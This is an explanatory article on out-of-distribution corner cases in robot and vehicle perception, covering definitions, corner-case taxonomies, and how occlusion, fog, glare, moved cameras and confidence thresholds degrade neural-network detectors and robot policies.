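# Out-of-distribution corner cases in robot perception and the safety hazards they create at runtime

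## What is a corner case, and when is an input out of distribution?

In robotics, a corner case is a rare or unusual situation that a perception system may handle badly. The perception system turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as where the ground is clear, where people are standing and which way a car is moving. Neural networks now do much of this work in road vehicles, drones, experimental aircraft landing systems and field robots, and engineers train them on large collections of example images. An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it is not the kind of input those examples represent. Many but not all corner cases are OOD, and many OOD inputs do no harm.

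### From the camera to the wheels

Suppose a small robot delivers parcels along city pavements, and its developers recorded all of their training images in clear daylight. Many times a second, its camera records a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A neural network, a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, converts these values into a list of objects and their positions. For each candidate object, the network computes a raw score per class, called a logit, and a formula converts each logit into a confidence between 0 and 1. The software keeps only the candidates whose confidence exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. A planner then chooses a path around the objects on the list, and a controller turns the path into wheel speeds. The planner receives only the list, so if a pedestrian's confidence is 0.48, the robot plans as though the pedestrian were not there.

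The multiplications contain millions of adjustable numbers. Developers set them by running the network on images that people have labelled, measuring how far the output differs from the labels, adjusting every number slightly to reduce the difference, and repeating. Then they test the network on images they held back. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, trace the core of the safety problem to this routine. Developers usually split one dataset into training and test images, so both sets come from the same distribution. Most networks also make a closed-world assumption, that every input belongs to one of the known categories. A good test score is therefore evidence of how the network will perform on similar images, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform in conditions the dataset lacks, such as a wet evening in November.

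### In distribution, out of distribution

A distribution assigns probabilities to possible inputs. One can picture the training distribution as the source of the training images, with its particular streets, camera, months and weather. An input is in distribution if it could have come from that source.

Researchers commonly distinguish two ways an input can fall outside the training distribution. In a covariate shift, the appearance of the input changes but the things in it stay familiar. For a delivery robot, this could be caused by fog, glare from a low sun or electrical noise in the camera. In a semantic shift, the input contains a kind of thing that is missing from the training data, such as a horse on the pavement. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) also counts new attributes of known classes and odd interactions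 between known objects as semantic shifts, so a bollard in an unfamiliar colour might be classed as either kind.

The outer boundary is also blurry. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an image classifier that was right 93.7% of the time on its original test set of small images in ten classes. As the images were brightened in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear which step takes the images out of distribution. The paper also cites a geometric result: in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, a new image is almost never a weighted average of the training images. It concludes that only the training data themselves are unambiguously in distribution. One could instead call a set of images OOD when a network's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. That definition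 is precise, but it applies to a set of images and a particular network, while a robot has to deal with one frame at a time.

### What the designers promise and what the network can do

Two other boundaries are easy to confuse with this one. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system should work. Dario and colleagues quote the European aviation regulator, EASA, which defines it for machine-learning components as the conditions under which a component "is specifically designed to function as intended", including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. The delivery robot's ODD might be pavements in one district, between eight and six, with no snow. People write down an ODD but not a training distribution, which is whatever the collected data happen to represent, and the two can differ greatly.

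Dario and colleagues used a public dataset for spotting runways from a landing aircraft. Their ODD was a cone of approach positions and attitudes, with limits such as being between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and within a few degrees of the ideal descent. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images, about 64%, lay inside the cone. They discarded the rest before training their own network. Had they kept them, more than a third of the images would have been in distribution but outside the ODD. The delivery robot has the opposite mismatch, because its ODD allows drizzle at three in the afternoon but its training data contain none.

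Model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular network gives acceptably correct answers. Guérin and colleagues write it as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where x is an input, f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. Retrain the network with a different architecture and the scope changes, though the data and the ODD have not. It also moves with the tolerance. In the runway study a predicted box had to overlap the true box by at least 0.7 (the shared area divided by the combined area), where most applications settle for 0.5, and a stricter tolerance means a smaller scope. Nobody can draw the boundary in advance, since that would take the true answer for every possible image.

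The terminology is still new, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" differently, to describe an input whose internal representation in the network lacks the meaningful features that the network's output normally relies on. The network could still give the right answer for such an input by luck. Below, model scope refers to whether the network's output is correct.

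These boundaries matter during operation because a runtime monitor can check for departures from them. A runtime monitor is a component that raises an alarm while the robot is running if a network's output should not be trusted. The robot can then switch to a fallback, a simpler or more cautious behaviour such as slowing down. Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should check for departures from the ODD, the training distribution or the model scope.

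### How the meaning of "corner case" developed

The phrase "corner case" comes from engineering tests, where it had a fairly exact meaning. Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) reproduces the wording of DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a 2019 terminology document for testing automated vehicles. Under that definition, a corner case combines two or more parameter values, each within the system's capabilities, into a rare condition that challenges the system. An edge case needs only one parameter, which either has an extreme value or is simply present. For the delivery robot, low sun, wet pavement and a pedestrian in pale clothing might each be manageable but together make a corner case. Fog that limits the camera's view to two metres would be an edge case. Writers on perception have mostly dropped this distinction.

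Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, noted that no accepted definition of a corner case existed and proposed one for driving: a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft entering the top of the picture and a pedestrian behaving erratically far from the car's path are both unpredictable but irrelevant to driving, so neither counts. To measure this, they combined a network that labels every pixel with one that predicts the next video frame from the previous ones, and used the prediction error as the sign of unpredictability. They restricted relevant objects to things that can move, namely people, riders and vehicles. This excludes a tree that has fallen across the road, though a network trained on clear roads could well misread it.

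*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) adopts that definition but covers a much wider range of cases. It refines a scheme, first published in 2020, that sorts corner cases into five levels by how hard they should be to detect in theory, from single pixels to events that unfold over time.

| Level | What is unusual | Road examples |
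|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values outside the expected range, across much of the image or in a few spots | Glare at a tunnel exit; dead pixels; a leaf on the windscreen |
| Domain | The general look or setting of the world | Heavy snow; a city-trained car in the countryside; traffic on the left after the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | A thing of an unfamiliar kind | A bear in a residential street; a person with a wheeled walking frame |
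| Scene | Known things in an odd place or in odd numbers | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration; a rush-hour jam |
| Scenario | A pattern over several images, which may be risky but known, new but harmless, or new and dangerous | Overtaking a cyclist; joining a motorway for the first time; a person stepping out from behind a trailer |

The catalogue does not really fit its compilers' starting definition. Dead pixels are not an object in a location, and the "new but harmless" scenarios do not increase the risk of collision. The catalogue works better as a checklist for people who collect data, and Breitenstein and colleagues wrote their examples partly as instructions for recording such scenes.

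Their scheme covered cameras only. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extended it to radar and to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) summarises how the extended scheme groups the levels into layers: a sensor layer for faults and disturbances such as dead pixels, a content layer for the domain, object and scene levels, and a temporal layer for scenarios. Heidecker and colleagues also added a method layer, for cases that arise from the learning method or from the distribution of its data. Unlike a bear or a snowstorm, a method-layer case may look ordinary to everyone except the developer who sees the network fail.

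Bogdoll and colleagues explain that an ODD description cannot list every corner case, because whoever writes it will not think of many of them. Tables of conditions can generate unusual combinations mechanically, but they miss cases that depend on the order of events.

### Corner cases as near-zero probability

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that lists of examples reflect what people find strange, without accounting for what the training set contains. For example, the older scheme classifies traffic jams as anomalies, but Schmidt and colleagues say that existing Level 3 cars from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Level 3 cars drive themselves under set conditions while a human stays ready to take over.

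They define corner cases by probability instead. Let x be a new sensor reading, y its true label, and P the probability distribution of the labelled training data. The reading is a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

In words, the training data make this combination of reading and label almost impossible. There are two main kinds. A semantic corner case satisfies

P(y) ≈ 0, P(patch) ≈ 0, P(x) > 0

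where "patch" is the part of the reading that the new object occupies. The label is new and so is that region, while the reading as a whole looks normal: a horse on a sunny pavement. A covariate corner case satisfies

P(x) ≈ 0, P(y) > 0

In a covariate shift, the whole reading looks unfamiliar but the labels are known, as with ordinary pedestrians in fog. Covariate and semantic shifts can occur together, as with a horse in fog. Most pixel-level and domain-level cases in the older scheme are covariate shifts, and most object-level and scene-level cases are semantic shifts.

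Corner cases are therefore relative to a dataset. If the delivery company records dusk images over a winter and retrains its network on them, dusk is by definition no longer a corner case, whether or not the new network handles it well.

The condition "≈ 0" is hard to apply to exact images. A 640 by 480 colour image holds 921,600 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than two million digits. Any exact image is extremely improbable, including another photograph of the same street a second later. If P is only the record of the training set, every new image has probability exactly zero and counts as a corner case. Reading the semantic formula as a statement about exact pixel values also causes a problem, because a whole picture can never be more probable than one patch of it. So P(x) > 0 has to mean something looser, that the general look of the scene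 is common.

In practice, "near zero" means "in a thinly populated region of some summary of the image". To detect covariate shift, Schmidt and colleagues take the internal values that a trained network computes from the image and average them over the picture to get a short list of numbers. They then measure how far that list lies from the lists for the training images, or use a smooth model of those lists to estimate their density at that point, and apply a cut-off. Their detector did well on most of the shifts they tried, but poorly on light fog. Someone must still choose the summary, which comes from a particular network, and the cut-off, although the formula seemed to have removed both choices.

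Schmidt and colleagues argue that images with light fog are not close to zero probability, so the detector's weak result on them agrees with the definition. On its own, this argument would make the detector impossible to refute, because any miss could be explained as an input that was not a corner case. As independent support, they report that light fog had only a minor effect on how accurately the networks labelled pixels, while dense fog had a significant one. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the network's accuracy, which is a matter of model scope and does not appear in the formula.

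### Dangerous is not the same as unfamiliar

When a child steps out from behind a parked van in front of the delivery robot, the robot may be too close to stop even if its network detects the child in the first frame where the child is visible. If the training set holds thousands of children and thousands of vans, this input is in distribution and within the model scope. Schmidt and colleagues call such situations risky but known. The robot needs a habit, which they phrase as "drive slowly near parked cars, since children can appear". Breitenstein and colleagues, however, list the person behind the trailer as an anomalous scenario, meaning one that training did not include. Which label is right depends on the dataset.

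Hidden people pose a further problem. Just before the child appears, the camera image shows a van and an empty pavement, and no test of that image alone can detect anything odd. Bogdoll and colleagues make the same point with three successive pictures of a pedestrian at a junction. A car hides the pedestrian in the second picture, so a description of that picture alone would not mention a pedestrian.

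Suppose the city repaints its bollards turquoise. No training image contains a turquoise bollard, so on a strict reading the input is out of distribution, yet the network may well detect the posts and the robot drive round them. An alarm would then delay the robot without preventing any harm. Conversely, the network may miss a pedestrian for no identifiable reason at noon on a clear day, in a street much like those in the training set. Dario and colleagues call these in-distribution errors, and neither checking the weather nor comparing the input with the training images would give any warning of them.

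### Fault, error, failure, hazard

Several more steps lie between a wrong output and an injury, and safety engineers have separate words for them. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never affect anything outside the system.

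In the delivery robot, the missing dusk images left a fault in the network during development. The fault stays dormant all summer, then becomes active one October evening, when the network leaves a pedestrian off its list of objects. For the robot as a whole, that omission is an error. If the next frame restores the pedestrian before the planner acts, the error doesn't affect the robot's behavior. If the omission persists and the robot keeps its speed when it should have slowed, the robot has failed. Which term applies depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the network is treated as a system in its own right, it had already failed when it delivered the wrong list.

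A hazard is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm, in this case a moving robot with a person in its path and too little room to stop. A hazard can arise without a perception fault, as with the child behind the van, and a perception failure on an empty pavement creates no hazard. Dependability covers the whole chain from fault to harm. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Its attributes include safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment), reliability (continuity of correct service) and availability (readiness for correct service). These attributes can conflict. For example, a delivery robot that stops at every turquoise bollard avoids hitting people but delivers very few parcels.

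## How can a small change in a scene put an input far from the training data?

If one thing changes in the delivery robot's view of the pavement on a clear day, such as a bin hiding a pedestrian's legs or a knock turning the camera by two degrees, a passer-by would still call it the same scene. How far the new image is from the old one depends on whether a person judges it or it is calculated from the pixels or the network's internal values.

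### Three distances

Perceptual distance is how different two scenes look to a person. People largely discount changes in overall brightness and small shifts of viewpoint, and no simple formula reproduces their judgements.

The pixel distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Raising all 921,600 numbers in a 640 by 480 colour image by 10, which most people would hardly notice, gives a distance of √921,600 × 10 = 9,600. Painting out a distant pedestrian who fills 20 by 50 pixels of the original image changes only 3,000 numbers. If each changes by 100, the distance is √3,000 × 100, or about 5,500. By this measure, the picture with no pedestrian is closer to the original than the slightly brighter one.

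Feature distance compares the network's internal values, called features, for the two images. Schmidt and colleagues used these features to detect covariate shift. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that methods for spotting unusual inputs often measure distance in features because distances and distributions are hard to model directly on images. If the training images varied in brightness, the features may change little when the picture is brighter and a lot when the pedestrian is missing. Feature distance can be too large, but it can also be too small if nothing in training required the network to separate two kinds of thing, because their features may then be nearly the same.

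How far these changes put an input from the training data depends on how much the training images vary in the same direction. If the delivery company recorded from dawn to dusk, the training set still contains images similar to one at half the usual brightness. But if every recording came from one camera on one bracket, the training images do not vary in mounting angle. Turning the camera by two degrees then moves the whole picture sideways by about 20 pixels for a lens that covers 60 degrees, and no training image shows the street from that angle.

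Few experiments measure feature distance directly. Most measure accuracy, which can fall both because the change removed information that no network could recover and because it left the remaining information in an unfamiliar form. Researchers can partly separate these effects by retraining the network on changed images or by undoing the change before the image reaches the network, since any accuracy this restores had been lost to unfamiliarity.

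### Partial occlusion

When an obstacle partly hides a pedestrian, only a small part of the image changes, but features that depend on the pedestrian's whole outline can change a lot. A second sensor may not help. A lidar pulse, for example, stops at the first opaque surface, so a parked car that hides a pedestrian's legs from the camera also hides them from a lidar mounted beside the camera.

In KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, the detector tested in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were farther away on average (16.9 m versus 13.2 m), so distance may account for some of the gap.

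A controlled test on a different task shows more clearly how accuracy falls as more of an object is covered. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tests a network that estimates which way an object faces, counting any answer within 30 degrees as correct. A black rectangle covered a growing share of the box around each object. Accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 74.8% as the covered share rose to 40%, then to 70.8% at 50%, 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. The network clearly tolerated some covering, although a black rectangle is cruder than a real obstacle, which has its own edges and textures.

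Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), pedestrian detectors' miss rates were on average 21.1 percentage points higher when hips, knees or ankles were hidden than when they were visible. The difference was 12.2 points for arms and shoulders and only 4.7 for eyes, ears or noses. The head mattered most, however, in an example from *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018). Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues moved a small patch across an image of a pedestrian and recorded the network's probability at each position. Only five of the 30 positions on the body pushed the probability below their cut-off, and all five were on the head. Both results can be right, because a small patch can cover a whole head but only a bit of a leg, whereas objects that hide legs on a street, such as parked cars, tend to hide much of the body too.

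Occlusion also sharply lowers the success rate of vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot motion. Researchers often test these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as using a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Masking 10%, 20% or 40% of the camera image had the worst effect, with the policies keeping on average only 32.7% of their undisturbed success rate.

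That benchmark's ranking of disturbances is probably more informative than the sizes of the drops it measured. Its mildest disturbance on average, adding irrelevant objects to the scene, still reduced the policies' success to 78% of normal, whereas a similar benchmark described below found that the smallest changes had almost no effect.

### Fog and smoke

Fog does two things to a camera image. Droplets scatter light from an object out of the line of sight, and they scatter daylight into it. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulate both with a standard optical formula:

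I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. d is the distance to the object in metres, and t is the share of the object's light that survives. The coefficient β measures how dense the fog is. Visibility, the distance at which contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value, is about 3/β.

| β per metre | Visibility | Light surviving from 50 m | Light surviving from 100 m |
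|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Suppose a pedestrian in a pale coat (pixel value 180) stands in front of a wall (120), both 100 m away. With β at 0.02 and white fog at 255, the coat becomes 245 and the wall 237. Their contrast shrinks from 60 levels to 8, while an object 5 m away keeps 90% of its contrast. Fog therefore changes how near things look relative to far things, and a network trained on images taken in clear air has had no examples of that change.

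Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, measured how much of the drop in detection in fog comes from the detector's unfamiliarity with fog. They added simulated fog at four densities to images from the Waymo driving dataset, then trained separate copies of one object detector, one on the clear images and one on each fog density. The figures below are recall, the share of real objects within 100 m that the detector found.

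| Training images | Tested in clear air | β = 0.03 | β = 0.06 | β = 0.09 | β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.363 | 0.276 | 0.196 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Fog, β = 0.03 | 0.346 | 0.337 | 0.304 | 0.265 | 0.225 |

In the densest fog, the detector trained on clear images found about a fifth of the objects it found in clear air. The detector trained on the thinnest fog found three times as many in the densest fog, despite never having trained on fog that dense, and lost little recall in clear air. So roughly half of the lost recall was due to unfamiliarity with fog. Much of the rest probably cannot be recovered, because at β = 0.12, objects 50 m away keep about 0.25% of their contrast, less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The fog was synthetic and recall was low even in clear air, so the proportions matter more than the absolute values.

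Lidar loses more light than a camera because its pulse crosses the fog twice. The fraction that survives is exp(−2αR), where R is the range and α corresponds to β, so a lidar pulse sent to a target at 50 m loses the same share of its light as a camera's view of something at 100 m. Fog also reflects some of the pulse. Panwar and colleagues describe how, when that reflection is stronger than the object's, the lidar records a point in mid-air, nearer than the object. *Fog-FWL* (2026) reports that in dense fog the sensor's usual step for picking out peaks in the returning light also discards most of the returns from objects, and proposes recovering them from the full signal.

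Fog has little effect on radar. A 77 GHz car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, and fog droplets, at 0.001 to 0.04 mm across, are far too small to scatter the signal much. Panwar and colleagues found in simulation that radar improved detection at every fog density, but they had left the radar data undegraded for this same reason, so their result largely follows from that assumption.

Real recordings are better evidence. *RADE-Net* (2026) collects results on K-Radar, a set of drives in varied weather, using average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections. One lidar detector scored 81.8 for cars in normal weather, 48.8 in fog and 37.2 in heavy snow. A radar detector scored 49.9, 52.8 and 44.5 in the same conditions. Each kind of weather comes from different drives with different traffic, which may explain the radar detector's higher score in fog. Still,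 the lidar detector lost more than half its score between normal weather and heavy snow, while the radar detector's score started much lower but stayed roughly level.

Smoke follows the same law, but its density varies from place to place, so the exponent becomes the sum of β along each line of sight. A plume can hide one part of the picture and leave the rest sharp, as an obstacle would. Dark smoke also absorbs light, which makes A grey or black instead of white.

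### Glare, darkness and a dirty lens

A low sun can push a camera's pixels to their maximum value, 255 in an 8-bit image. If a coat and the wall behind it both reach that value, later processing cannot recover the difference between them. In darkness the camera collects so little light that random noise is about as strong as the signal, and a longer exposure blurs anything that moves. Darkness has little effect on lidar and radar because lidar emits its own light and radar its own radio waves.

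For robot arms, the main evidence on lighting comes from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. Some versions changed the colour and direction of the simulated lamps, the highlights and the shadows, while others changed the background textures or the camera's viewpoint. Later papers tested newer policies on the same benchmark. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) report results for π0.5, a large policy with extensive pretraining, and for their own much smaller w²VLA. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for ABot-M0, and *Leap-VLA* (2026) for Leap-VLA. The table shows the percentage of tasks each policy completed.

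| Policy | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Background changed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 | Fei and colleagues |
| π0.5 | 72.0 | 96.1 | 95.2 | Tsagkas and colleagues |
| w²VLA | 9.8 | 87.0 | 87.5 | Tsagkas and colleagues |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7 | 94.9 | 94.1 | *RoboSeed* |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2 | 53.5 | 55.6 | *Leap-VLA* |

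Changes in lighting barely lowered the success rate of π0.5, which completed 96.9% of the unaltered tasks. Fei and colleagues attribute much of this kind of tolerance to a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes little when the room does. When they replaced the main camera's images with black frames, three policies still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero. Leap-VLA shows the opposite pattern, handling changes in viewpoint well and changes in lighting poorly, so the ranking of changes by danger differs between networks. The lighting tests all alter lamps in a simulated room, so they are weak evidence of how a policy would handle low sun shining straight into a lens.

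Policies differ even more in how well they tolerate blur. Chen and colleagues smeared the image over 5, 9 and then 15 pixels, as a long exposure might. π0.5 kept 67.0%, 35.6% and 0.5% of its normal success rate, while a policy called TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three levels.

Water or dirt on the lens is too close for the camera to focus on, so it appears as a soft blotch or a general blur. It also stays in the same part of the image as the robot moves, unlike a parked van, which the robot soon passes. Chen and colleagues simulated splashes of water, milk, coffee or juice over 5%, 17% or 36% of the image, and these harmed performance less on average than the slightly larger masks described above. Under simulated defocus, which blurs the whole image, the seven policies kept between 23.4% and 67.7% of their normal success. Weather can also block the camera on real drives. *RAF* (2026) sorted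 the 58 drives in K-Radar by image quality and found that snow, rain or fog hid the entire view in nine of them and part of it in another 28.

### A moved camera

Knocking or remounting a camera is among the most damaging changes in robot-arm tests, even though the scene stays the same and little of it leaves the picture. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that six policies averaged only 58.3% success under camera changes, and that their ranking on unaltered tasks was a poor predictor of their robustness.

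*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of altering eleven aspects of a robot's hardware, each at five levels, with 500 simulated attempts for every combination of task group, alteration and level. The mildest level, which included a two-degree twist of the camera or a five-degree move around the workspace, lowered the average success rate across all eleven alterations only slightly, from 93.2% to 91.4%. The two-degree knock from the start of this section may well be harmless, then, even though no training image shares its exact viewpoint. At the third level, the camera moved 20 degrees around the workspace and up to a fifth closer or farther, and success fell to 44.8%.

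Cui and colleagues checked the camera tests frame by frame and found that a needed object was out of view for the entire test in only about 5% of them. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23% after the camera moved 35 degrees, even though every needed object was visible in every test.

w²VLA completed 88.6% of unaltered tasks but 9.8% with the camera moved, and Tsagkas and colleagues identify a likely mechanism. The network locates the target object in the image and learns to convert that position into an arm movement. The conversion is correct only for the camera position used in training, so when the camera moves, the network can locate the object perfectly in the image and still send the arm to the wrong place.

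When a moved camera makes the view unfamiliar, restoring the familiar view can improve a policy's success. *CoRe-VLA* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs the image the original camera would have produced and passes it to the unchanged policy. With the camera 0.9 m from its usual place, π0.5 succeeded 13.8% of the time on the raw images and 71.5% on the reconstructed ones. A similar method in *Homeward* (2026) helped OpenVLA-OFT greatly under severe camera shifts but lowered its success from 93.5% to 87.4% under the mildest ones. Another approach is to train a policy for varied cameras from the start. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that such a policy lost 0.81 percentage points at new camera positions, while π0.5 lost 16.

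Training on changed scenes helps little with kinds of change it did not include. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version also trained on the LIBERO-Plus changes. The extra training helped when the main camera moved, but not when the wrist camera did, because the wrist camera's mounting never varied in the training images.

If a lidar's mount turns by two degrees and the software still uses the old angle, it will place an object 20 m away about 0.7 m from its true position. That is enough to make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the robot's path.

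### An unfamiliar object

A horse on the pavement changes only the patch of the image it fills, so the pixel distance is small. The feature distance may be large, if the horse produces features unlike any from training, or small, if the network gives it much the same features as a familiar object. In the second case, even a careful measurement of feature distance would not show that the input is unusual. Lidar and radar pulses reflect off a horse as they do off a car, but a network trained to detect cars and people may still discard the returns.

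Adding unfamiliar objects to a scene often does little harm. When Fei and colleagues added extra objects, several policies performed only slightly worse. Moving the target object reduced performance much more, which suggests that those policies had partly memorised where objects usually were. In tests on a real arm, Tsagkas and colleagues replaced toy vegetables with objects such as a soda can and toothpaste. Their policy usually chose the right object and always attempted the right action. Its failures came from objects whose shapes needed a different movement.

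A familiar object can also become hard to recognise because of what surrounds it. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies kitchenware partly by the kitchen around it, and so fails to recognise a pan left on a sofa. In the pedestrian image from Cheng and colleagues, four of the nine positions where their patch did the most damage were outside the pedestrian's body, which may reflect a similar reliance on surroundings. The background column in the table above suggests that many recent robot policies depend less on surroundings, at least when only the textures change.

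### Several changes at once

Outdoors, these changes often occur together. For example, fog can wet the lens, and a low sun casts long shadows. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to a dataset of stray objects on roads so that researchers could study a covariate shift (the fog) and a semantic shift (the objects) in the same image.

Fei and colleagues tested whether the damage simply adds up. They took six kinds of change and applied them to OpenVLA-OFT singly and in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. Their measure of interaction, a covariance among the successful trials, is negative exactly when

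s₁₁ / s₀₀ < (s₁₀ / s₀₀) × (s₀₁ / s₀₀)

A robot that keeps 90% of its successes under new lighting alone and 60% with a moved camera alone would keep 54% under both changes if their effects were independent. The measured pairs consistently did worse than this kind of calculation predicts, so tests of one change at a time overstate how well a robot will perform outdoors. Testing combinations takes much more work, because the 22 disturbances in LIBERO-MOR, at three strengths each, make 66 settings when applied singly and 2,079 when applied in pairs.

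## Why can the network's decision change abruptly?

The network's raw scores change continuously as fog thickens or a pedestrian steps behind a parked van. Much of the abruptness comes from converting these scores into the planner's list of objects, because an object is either on the list or not. But the scores themselves can also change substantially when the scene looks almost the same to a person.

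### From a score to a choice

A classifier picks the class with the highest logit. It usually converts logits to confidences with the softmax formula, which for class k is

confidence_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

where f_r is the logit for class r and the sum runs over all the classes. With two classes only the gap between the logits matters. If the winner leads by L, its confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−L))

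With two classes, a logit lead of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a lead of 0.4 gives 0.60 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The inputs at which the two logits tie form the decision boundary. The network labels a shape "pedestrian" on one side of this boundary and "post" on the other.

Detectors also discard detections whose confidence falls below a threshold, so a small drop in confidence can remove an object entirely. Suppose the delivery robot keeps only detections above 0.695. If a pedestrian's confidence slips from 0.70 to 0.69, the lead shrinks only from 0.85 to 0.80, but the pedestrian drops off the list. A fall from 0.99 to 0.70 is 29 times as large, yet it would leave the list unchanged. A lower threshold would keep this pedestrian, but it would also admit more false detections, and some other object would then be just above the new cut-off. *Multi-object tracking* software, which links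 detections from frame to frame, has the same problem. *ByteTrackV2* (2023) describes the threshold as a sensitive setting that needs careful tuning.

A detector's confidence score can also swing across any reasonable threshold. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a car with emergency lights through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. They had no access to Tesla's own detectors, so they ran publicly available ones on the footage. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, it repeatedly dipped below 0.4. One detector's score was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. In footage from another dashboard camera, the confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate as the flashing. The scores also depended on the colour of the lights. One detector scored the car above 0.9 in 90%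 of frames with blue lights, but with red and blue lights a fifth of its scores were below 0.4.

### Many small shifts

The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. When the features shift, the change in one class's logit lead over another is therefore the sum of each feature's shift times the difference between its weights for the two classes.

Suppose "pedestrian" leads "post" by 0.4, and the network has 1,000 features, each with a weight difference of 0.05. A slight change in the light shifts every feature by 0.01, always in the direction that favours "post". The total shift is

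1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5

The lead of "pedestrian" over "post" falls from 0.4 to −0.1, which flips the label, although no single feature moves by more than 0.01. Confidence only drops from 0.60 for "pedestrian" to 0.52 for "post", so it gives little warning.

This is the worst case, because all the shifts push in the same direction. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be √1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.016, which is 25 times too small to close the gap. More than 900 of the 1,000 shifts would have to push toward "post" for shifts of this size to flip the label.

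*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can defeat a classifier. The paper's method raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount, whichever increases the network's error. On handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

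Nobody designs fog to defeat a robot, so how much of this carries over to natural changes? Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how far an image must move before its label changes. Let r be the distance to the decision boundary by the shortest route, and d the number of values in the image. If the boundary is not too sharply curved, then

- a change in a random direction must have a length of about √d × r
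- the worst change within a random set of m directions must have a length of about √(d/m) × r

For the 640 by 480 colour image used earlier, √d is 960, so random camera noise would have to be about a thousand times as large as the worst-case change to alter the network's decision. But if an adversary could control 1% of the directions, ten times the worst-case change would be enough. The formulas matched the paper's tests on image-recognition networks of the time.

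Weather fits neither formula. It can vary in only a few ways, such as the density and colour of the fog, and nothing selects these to do the most damage. But fog's effects are far from random, because it lowers contrast at every distant edge at once and networks rely heavily on edges. Natural changes probably lie somewhere between random and worst-case changes, but the theory does not establish where.

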